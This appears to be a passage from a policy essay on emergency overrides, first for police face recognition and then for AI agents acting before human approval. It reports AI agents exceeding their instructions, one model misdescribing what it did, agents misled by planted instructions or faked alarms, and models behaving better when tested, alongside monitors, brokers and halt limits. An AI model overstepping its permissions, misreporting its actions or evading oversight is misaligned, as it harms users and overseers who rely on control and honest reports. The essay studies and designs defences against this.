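| Shooting down an incoming missile | Tracks from several radars | Debris, or the loss of a misidentified aircraft | Approve the category in advance, with a human supervisor |
| Looking for a kidnapped child with live face recognition | An earlier police report | Police learn where someone is | Emergency override, with review within hours |
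| Detaining people under martial law | Very little | Loss of liberty, and perhaps of elected government | Prior authorization, with people making the arrests |

Michael's missile example is a good argument for letting software act within seconds against missiles, but not against people. A missile attack leaves physical evidence that a leader can't easily invent. But whether a political movement threatens the state is a matter of judgment, and the leader who claims the emergency may benefit from it.

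### Testing one design against a false claim

Suppose a country wants police to be able to use live face recognition at once after a bomb threat. The designers settle on these rules:

1. Only the interior minister or one named deputy may invoke the override, using a physical security key and a second login.
2. The system checks the credential and looks for a police incident report filed before the request. It cannot check whether the bomb exists.
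3. Each use covers at most 10 people, in one city, for 24 hours. The minister cannot extend it. Members of parliament, judges and registered journalists may not be on the list without a judge's prior approval.
4. Before the search starts, the system automatically sends the list and the stated reason to a judge on call and to the data protection authority. The minister controls neither of them, and the judge can stop the search at any time.
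5. If no judge has approved the search after 24 hours, it ends. Police lose access to the results, and the court keeps a sealed record.

These rules should stop most outsiders, including criminals who forge emergency requests, because they would need the key as well as a convincing story. A minister who lies is harder to stop. Suppose the minister has a loyal officer file a false bomb report and then lists 10 people who are organizing a protest. The search begins because the credential is genuine, the report exists and none of the 10 is on the protected list.

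The 24-hour limit offers these people little protection. If the system finds two of them an hour, police will find all 10 within five hours, but probably only one if the judge reads the notice and stops the search after 30 minutes. Immediate notice to someone who can stop the search matters more here than the deadline. Notice works only if a judge is awake and has enough information to doubt the claim, so it should identify the people on the list and explain how each is connected to the bomb.

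The judge might hesitate to stop a search that could prevent an explosion. One solution is to let the judge restrict the search without ending it. For example, the system could keep looking for the two people with some link to explosives and stop looking for the other eight until the minister supplied evidence about them.

The minister could also use the override repeatedly. With 10 new names every day, the police could look for 300 people in a month, even if judges later refused every request. The rules should therefore require prior approval for any further use within 30 days. In a real second bomb threat, the search would then have to wait for approval from the judge on call. The wait could be short if the judge decided as quickly as Utah's judges do on electronic warrants, but the country would need a backup judge for nights when the first didn't answer.

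Next, the minister might order technicians to raise the limit from 10 people to 10,000 or to turn off the notices. No such change should take effect without a second key held by the courts. The notices should also come from a server that the ministry does not run. Otherwise, the minister could appear to follow every rule while the judge received no notices.

If the search can't start until the judge's office receives the notice, a bomber could disable the override by cutting the network connection. But if the search can start without notice, the minister could avoid notifying the judge by having someone unplug a cable. The designers could allow a search without notice for one hour and for only three people, and require the police to send an officer to the judge's home in the meantime.

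The design also depends on the reviewers being independent. A minister who has intimidated the judges could expect them to approve a false claim and could then keep using the system for as long as they allowed. Sending the same notice to a parliamentary committee that includes opposition members would make this harder to hide. A rule that the data protection authority must tell everyone on the list within 90 days, unless a court outside the capital agrees to a delay, would also make it harder to hide, because people who knew they had no connection to a bomb could then challenge the search.

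The ministry could evade these limits by buying another face recognition system without them. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to apply the rules to every system the police use, and let auditors compare the ministry's purchases and computer use with the searches it has reported. Human officers should still make the arrests, and they should see either the name of the judge who approved the search or a clear warning that no judge has. An officer told to arrest a well-known protest organizer over a bomb, without a judge's approval, would then at least have a reason to ask questions.

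## Letting an AI agent act before approval

In the face recognition example, a minister claims the emergency and software carries out the search. An AI agent could also decide that waiting for permission would do too much harm. An agent that looks after a company's servers might notice a fault spreading at 3 a.m., get no answer from the engineer on call, and change the settings. The agent would then be the invoker, and the engineer would review its decision afterwards.

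### The case for acting first

Some faults spread faster than people can respond. Suppose a bad software update disables one server, and the number of failed servers doubles every two minutes as the others take on extra work. If an engineer needs 14 minutes to wake up, log in and find the cause, 128 servers will have failed by then. An agent that stopped the fault after two minutes would have limited the failures to two servers.

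Attacks on computer systems can also move quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* warns that AI can help attackers steal passwords and speed up their attacks. If defenders have to wait for a manager's approval before cutting off a stolen account, the attacker can keep using it in the meantime. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites practitioners who argue more generally that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents' work.

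The other argument is that people may stop reading requests if an agent asks permission for every step. Prior authorization then still causes delay but no longer prevents much harm.

### What happens when people approve everything

The best measurements come from Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets its model Claude write software and run commands on a user's computer. In its original mode, Claude asks before it runs most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

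Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The researchers gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that checks what an agent is about to do. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Requiring the human testers' approval as well would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%, because the testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed.

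The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked on someone else's code in an artificial setting, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But its data from ordinary use are consistent with the finding. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission requests, much as hospital staff borrow a colleague's login to avoid access limits.

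People do pay attention to some approval requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, which suggests that organizations should ask people for fewer approvals, each covering more of the work.

The classifier is a faster form of prior authorization, like an electronic warrant, rather than an emergency override, because it checks the command before it runs. So approval fatigue is mainly a reason to improve the prior check. An override is useful only when the automatic check blocks the command or is inconclusive, nobody is available to decide, and waiting would do serious harm.

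### How an agent could misjudge an emergency

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may try too hard to finish the task, misunderstand what its action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen the last in practice. Any of the four could also lead an agent to misuse an override.

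Honest mistakes may be the most common kind of unjustified override, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is an emergency, and that the agent recognizes 99% of emergencies but also mistakes 1% of ordinary situations for emergencies. In 10,000 situations, it would use the override about 101 times, and about 100 of those uses would be unjustified.

An attacker could add to these mistakes by faking an emergency with a false temperature reading or a forged alarm. Neither contains an instruction, so software that looks for planted instructions could easily let them through. Developers have made progress against attacks that do use planted instructions. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, outside researchers tried 72 such attacks 10 times each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with a classifier running, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded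 against an OpenAI model in a comparable mode.

The agent could also treat urgency as an excuse. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, it may learn, without any secret plan, to interpret "emergency" broadly whenever a rule blocks it, as FBI staff did with "exigent". In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier approved 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. A claim of urgency would give the classifier another weak basis for approving an action.

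Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding Claude's explanations from the classifier, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier also can't see the output of Claude's tools, which protects it from planted instructions but would also hide the alarms and readings needed to confirm an emergency. A check on an emergency override should therefore get its evidence directly from a monitoring system rather than through the agent.

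Using many copies of one model makes all these errors worse because the copies can fail together. Suppose that 100 officials each have an independent 2% chance of misreading the same ambiguous alarm. On average two will get it wrong, and the chance that 10 or more will is about 1 in 29,000. If 100 copies of one model always respond identically, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 get it wrong. Real copies see different information and vary somewhat in their responses, so they would fall between these extremes. Using agents from several companies may help less than it seems to, because products with different names can share an underlying model, as Telukunta and colleagues note.

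### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

OpenAI canceled the planned October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. For retroactive approval, the inaccurate account is at least as serious as the act, because a reviewer who relied on it could approve something that never happened.

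Other models have gone beyond their instructions too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved an Anthropic model and two involved an OpenAI model. We can't calculate a rate without the number of test runs, and models may behave differently when researchers ask them to attack computers than when they do office work.

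In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model before the canceled one, received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

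These results are encouraging for ordinary work, but the canceled model came after the improved one, so a company can't assume that each new version will be safer with an override than the last. It would need to test the override again whenever it changed the model.

### Replacing the fear of punishment

Penalties such as dismissal, damages or prison help deter officials, but it isn't clear that they matter to an AI agent, so a designer needs other ways to prevent misuse.

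| Human safeguard | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Withdrawing the agent's permissions | Other copies may keep theirs |
| Learning from discipline | Retraining the model | Slow, and may not fix the cause |
| Fear of damages or prison | Making the developer or operator liable | Influences the company, not the agent during the act |
| Testimony under oath | A log kept by a separate system | Records the action better than the reason |
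| Colleagues who object | A check by a person or a different model | People may be too slow, and models may share errors |

Withdrawing permissions works best. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which agents never hold the passwords needed to change a company's servers. A separate program, the broker, holds that authority, checks each approved request, and creates a temporary credential for that action alone. When the researchers canceled unused approvals, the broker began rejecting all of them within 5.2 seconds. Withdrawing permission stops an agent from misusing it again but does not deter the first misuse.

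Retraining is less dependable. A developer could use overrides that reviewers refused to train the model to act differently, but the model might learn only which explanations reviewers accept, rather than when an override is justified. Developers should therefore judge the retrained model by its actions in new situations, including some in which an unjustified override would be easy to defend.

Liability gives an incentive to people who can respond to it. If a hosting company had to pay for every outage its agent caused, its managers would have a reason to restrict the agent's powers before the first accident. A small company that couldn't pay for a large accident would have less reason to be careful, so the law might need to require insurance.

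Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect. Engineers can put a model in nearly the same situation many times to see how often it invents an emergency, which nobody can do with a police officer at someone's door. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed past misbehavior. The main drawback is that a model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested.

### Checking the result instead of the request

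In a 2024 paper, Shishir Patil and colleagues described GoEX, a system that runs actions proposed by a language model and is designed to let agents act before review. They pointed out that people find it hard to tell what code will do, but can often tell quickly whether they like the result. They called checking the result "post-facto validation".

The approach depends on two protections. The first is undo, which Povey's optimistic security also required 25 years earlier. In a database, GoEX can keep a change provisional until the user accepts it, or make the change and store a command that reverses it. For files, it can save earlier versions. For an online service, it can have the language model write a request that cancels the original one.

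The second protection is damage confinement, which limits the harm an agent can do when undo fails or doesn't exist. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a user's email but not send any can't embarrass the user in front of a client.

Each form of undo has a weakness. A provisional database change can block other people from editing the same data, so it can't stay pending overnight for a reviewer. An agent that misunderstood the original action may also write a faulty reversal. The GoEX paper presented a design and open research questions, but did not establish how often people would notice a bad result in time.

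Later work tested undo in more demanding settings. In 2025 Yinfang Chen and colleagues described STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. The agents treat a repair as a transaction, a set of changes that either all stay or all disappear. If a repair leaves the system in worse condition, they reverse the changes and try something else. Only one agent may make changes at a time, because an undo could otherwise erase another agent's work. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Undo seems to have made the agents more useful as well as safer, since they could try a repair without being certain that it would work.

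Robots are harder to control this way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a separate control layer that could interrupt a robot's actions and return it to a safe state. When conditions changed during a task, robots continued unsafely 22.2% of the time with the layer and every time without it. The layer's recovery success rate was 90.7%, but it detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose while a robot was running, and a problem has to be noticed before it can be undone.

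Many acts also have effects that remain after a successful undo.

| Act | What undo can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a server's settings | The old settings | Payments that failed in the meantime |
| Deleting a file | The last saved copy | The loss of later work |
| Sending a message | Sometimes, its removal from the recipient's inbox | What people read and did because of it |
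| Revealing a password | Security, once someone changes it | Anything an intruder did first |
| Revealing personal data | Almost nothing | Copies in other people's hands |
| Firing a weapon | Nothing | Deaths, injuries and retaliation |

A short delay can make some of these acts reversible. If an email system holds an agent's messages for ten minutes, a person can cancel one before anyone reads it. But a warning about a fire can't wait ten minutes, so the delay is least useful in the emergencies where someone might want the override.

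Public documents about AI agents cover monitoring much more than repairing the agents' mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical guides and similar documents. It found clear evidence of monitoring records in 37, a way to recover from a bad action in 2, and a way for people to challenge one in 1. The researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Even if a company has a perfect record of an agent canceling someone's appointment, that person still needs a way to challenge the cancellation.

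### Who should hold the override

The safest design reserves break-glass access for people. In He and Yu's system, a trained human operator can sign an emergency request, which triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. Agents never have access to the credentials for this, so an attacker who deceived an agent would gain no emergency powers.

The drawback is that the broker may block repairs when the system is failing. It blocks the agent if it can't check whether an approval is still valid. It also compares the servers' current state with their state at the time of approval, and may reject a request if they have changed. Servers change constantly during an outage, so the broker could reject many sensible repairs. He and Yu rely on a human operator in such cases, which works only if one is available.

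Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to sort an agent's actions into three groups by impact and reversibility. The agent may take low-risk, reversible actions freely and medium-risk actions if it notifies an operator, but it needs a person's approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

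Because these groups don't change during an emergency, an agent can't turn a forbidden action into a permitted one by declaring a crisis. But some useful emergency actions, such as moving all of a company's traffic to backup servers, are too disruptive to allow all the time. A bounded override could permit a few of them while an independent alarm is active.

A household circuit breaker works roughly like a narrow emergency override. It cuts the power without prior approval, but only when it detects too much current, and a person has to switch the power back on. People accept this because the trigger is physical, the action is protective and the breaker can do nothing else. An agent with an equally narrow override would have little room for its own judgment, and the people who set its limits would have made most of the decision in advance.

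### What developers tell their models

AI developers generally tell their models not to take drastic action on their own judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to strongly prefer conventional, expected behavior. If Claude thinks something is seriously wrong, it should raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue. Anthropic also tells it not to take high-stakes actions that the people responsible for it have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, and not to resist when they legitimately try to stop it.

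Anthropic gives several reasons that also weigh against letting an AI agent act before approval. Claude often lacks the wider context, can't always check a claim or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deception meant to trigger such an action. Because copies of Claude share the same design, their mistakes can also multiply. The constitution says that when Claude is working alone, the moment before a destructive action is when pausing for a person is most likely to be worth the delay.

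A blanket rule against acting without permission will sometimes produce the wrong result. Anthropic acknowledges that doing so may sometimes be good, but accepts the loss because nobody can yet verify an AI system's judgment well enough. The case for the rule would weaken if developers could show that a model almost never mistook an ordinary situation for an emergency.

The constitution contains one small emergency exception. A business can restrict the subjects Claude discusses, but if someone's life is at risk, Claude should still give basic safety information or direct the person to emergency services. This exception permits a simple protective act and leaves the decision with a human.

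OpenAI took a similar position in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. As of late 2025, the company told them to stay within an agreed scope, to avoid making hard-to-reverse changes without approval, and not to act as enforcers of law or morality. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people, which is a broad aim rather than a rule for emergencies such as a server failure.

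None of these policies prevents a company from approving emergency actions in advance. An agent that moves traffic during an outage because its operator told it beforehand to do that is following instructions. The policies rule out an agent giving itself a new power because it thinks the situation is serious enough.

### How much an agent can do before someone stops it

Review deadlines written for people can be far too long for software. The table shows how many actions an agent could take within several periods at a rate of 20 a minute.

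| Time before the agent stops | Example | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds | Longest delay in He and Yu's test | About 2 |
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's limit for halting a research job | About 12 |
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's limit for dismissing an alert | 600 |
| 24 hours | EU deadline for requesting approval of urgent face recognition | 28,800 |
| 7 days | FISA's limit without a court order | 201,600 |

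The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It is the time between an order to halt and the moment the model stops producing output. An agent that continued for 24 hours would take about 2,500 times as many actions as one that stopped in 35 seconds.

But a person or system first has to order the halt. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and that work must pause if staff can't dismiss a possible breach within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, the agent could take 1,200 actions before the order and about 12 after it. A faster halt would make little difference unless OpenAI also noticed and judged problems sooner.

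OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that closely monitoring AI models uses about 20% as much computing power as running them, according to TechSpot. A company might reduce that amount by watching agents most closely while an override is active.

Counting actions can also understate the harm. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs), but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An agent limited to 12 actions could still do great damage if each one affected 2,000 pods, so the limit should cover how much each action can affect as well as the number of actions.

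### Conditions for a limited override

In the earlier comparison of waiting and acting first, the value of an override depended heavily on the type of action. When an unjustified act did 100 times as much harm as a delay, the override was worth having only with at most one unjustified use for every 20 justified ones, even with good review and repair. If the agent may take only mild actions, so that an unjustified one does no more harm than a delay, the override is worth having with up to five unjustified uses for every justified one, given the same quality of review.

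An agent has to be more accurate when its actions are more harmful. If one situation in 10,000 is a real emergency, an agent with the harmful actions must raise a false alarm in no more than about 1 in 200,000 ordinary situations. For an agent with the mild actions, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. To be 95% confident of meeting these standards, engineers would need about 600,000 test runs without a false alarm for the harmful actions and 6,000 for the mild ones. Only the 6,000 runs seem realistic for most organizations.

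A limited override should therefore meet these conditions:

1. **Protective, reversible actions.** People choose the permitted actions beforehand and test the undo for each one. The agent can't add to the list.
2. **An outside trigger.** A monitoring system that the agent can't change must show signs of the emergency, so the agent's own claim is never enough.
3. **Caps shared by all copies.** The limits cover the number of actions, their reach and their duration. If 100 copies could each take five actions, they could take 500 in total.
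4. **A protected log.** A separate system records the trigger and every action. The agent can add an explanation but can't edit the record.
5. **Immediate notice.** The system alerts a named person who has the power to stop the agent, with a second person as backup.
6. **A default of stopping.** If nobody approves the override before the deadline, the agent loses it and can't start another.

Something other than the agent should enforce these limits. OpenAI found that a model retained instructions less reliably during long tasks, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and improved its retention through further training. An agent could likewise lose a limit written only in its instructions, but a broker that refuses actions over the limit doesn't depend on what the agent retains.

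The shared cap may be the hardest condition to meet with current products. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of two main unsolved problems. Most systems check whether an agent may take the next action, but it is harder to notice that 50 permitted actions add up to something nobody would have allowed.

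Stopping by default also has drawbacks. OpenAI already uses such a rule for its own models, halting a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It has also warned that safeguards on one model may interrupt legitimate long-running tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Stopping halfway through a repair can leave a system worse off than finishing or never starting, so designers need to decide in advance what state the agent should leave the system in when its time runs out.

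### Testing the conditions on a server outage

Suppose an online shop processes 1,000 payments a minute. Its engineers let an agent take three emergency actions: moving traffic to backup servers, restoring the previous version of the software, and turning away some incoming requests. The agent may act only if two separate monitors show that more than 20% of payments are failing and the engineer on call hasn't answered within two minutes. Together, all copies of the agent may take at most five actions in 20 minutes, and no action may affect more than a quarter of the servers.

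At 3:00 a.m., half of all payments begin to fail. The engineer doesn't answer an alert sent at 3:02, so at 3:04 the agent moves a quarter of the traffic to the backups. The failure rate drops, and by 3:08 the agent has moved the rest. At most about 4,000 payments have failed. If the agent had waited for the engineer, who logs in at 3:14, about 7,000 would have failed before anyone began a repair.

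The engineer now reviews the log and can keep the change or reverse it. If the engineer had still not responded by 3:24, the agent would have lost the override, but the traffic would have stayed on the backups because moving it back automatically would have restarted the outage.

A false alarm would also be tolerable. If payments were failing because of a problem at a bank, moving the traffic wouldn't help, but the engineer could reverse it in the morning. The override meets the conditions, with three changes based on the test.

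Restoring the previous software version isn't always reversible. If the new version has saved orders in a new format, the old one may be unable to read them. Engineers should label each update as safe or unsafe to reverse before they release it, and the agent should not reverse the unsafe ones.

An attacker might cause failures to force traffic onto the backup servers if those have weaker security. The company should protect both sets equally. It should also limit the number of overrides per week, since repeated outages may mean that someone has learned how to trigger the override.

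A network failure could stop the agent from sending the alert. The company could provide a second route, such as text messages over a mobile network. If both routes failed, the agent should not use the override. This rule would make some long outages longer, but without it the agent could act unsupervised whenever it lost its connection.

### Testing the conditions on a military strike

Suppose an agent controls armed drones at a remote base. It loses contact with its commander, and its sensors show what appear to be rocket launchers preparing to fire. It estimates an 80% chance of an attack within five minutes.

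A strike fails the first condition because nobody can reverse it, and the other conditions can't make up for that. A cap of one strike could still allow dozens of deaths, an alert would reach the commander after the explosion, and stopping by default has no effect on a missile that has already hit. The log would help only with the later investigation.

A supporter could object that people also die when the agent waits for approval. Suppose a correct strike would save 10 people and a mistaken one would kill 10. If the strike has an 80% chance of being correct, it would save 8 lives and take 2 on average, so on those figures the agent should fire.

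The calculation depends on the 80% figure, which nobody could test properly. Engineers can cause thousands of practice outages and count the agent's mistakes, but they can't stage surprise attacks by a real enemy, who will try to behave in ways the designers didn't foresee. The count of 10 deaths also leaves out retaliation, which could turn one mistaken strike into a war.

If an agent were allowed to fire on launchers whenever it lost contact with its commander, an enemy could provoke a strike near a village or a neutral country's troops by jamming the radio and displaying fake launchers there.

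Unlike a system that shoots down incoming rockets, the agent in this example would attack people on the ground because of what it expected them to do. It could still sound the alarm, try other ways to reach the commander, and send its sensor readings to another base. If it were wrong, the people at the base would have spent a few minutes in a shelter.
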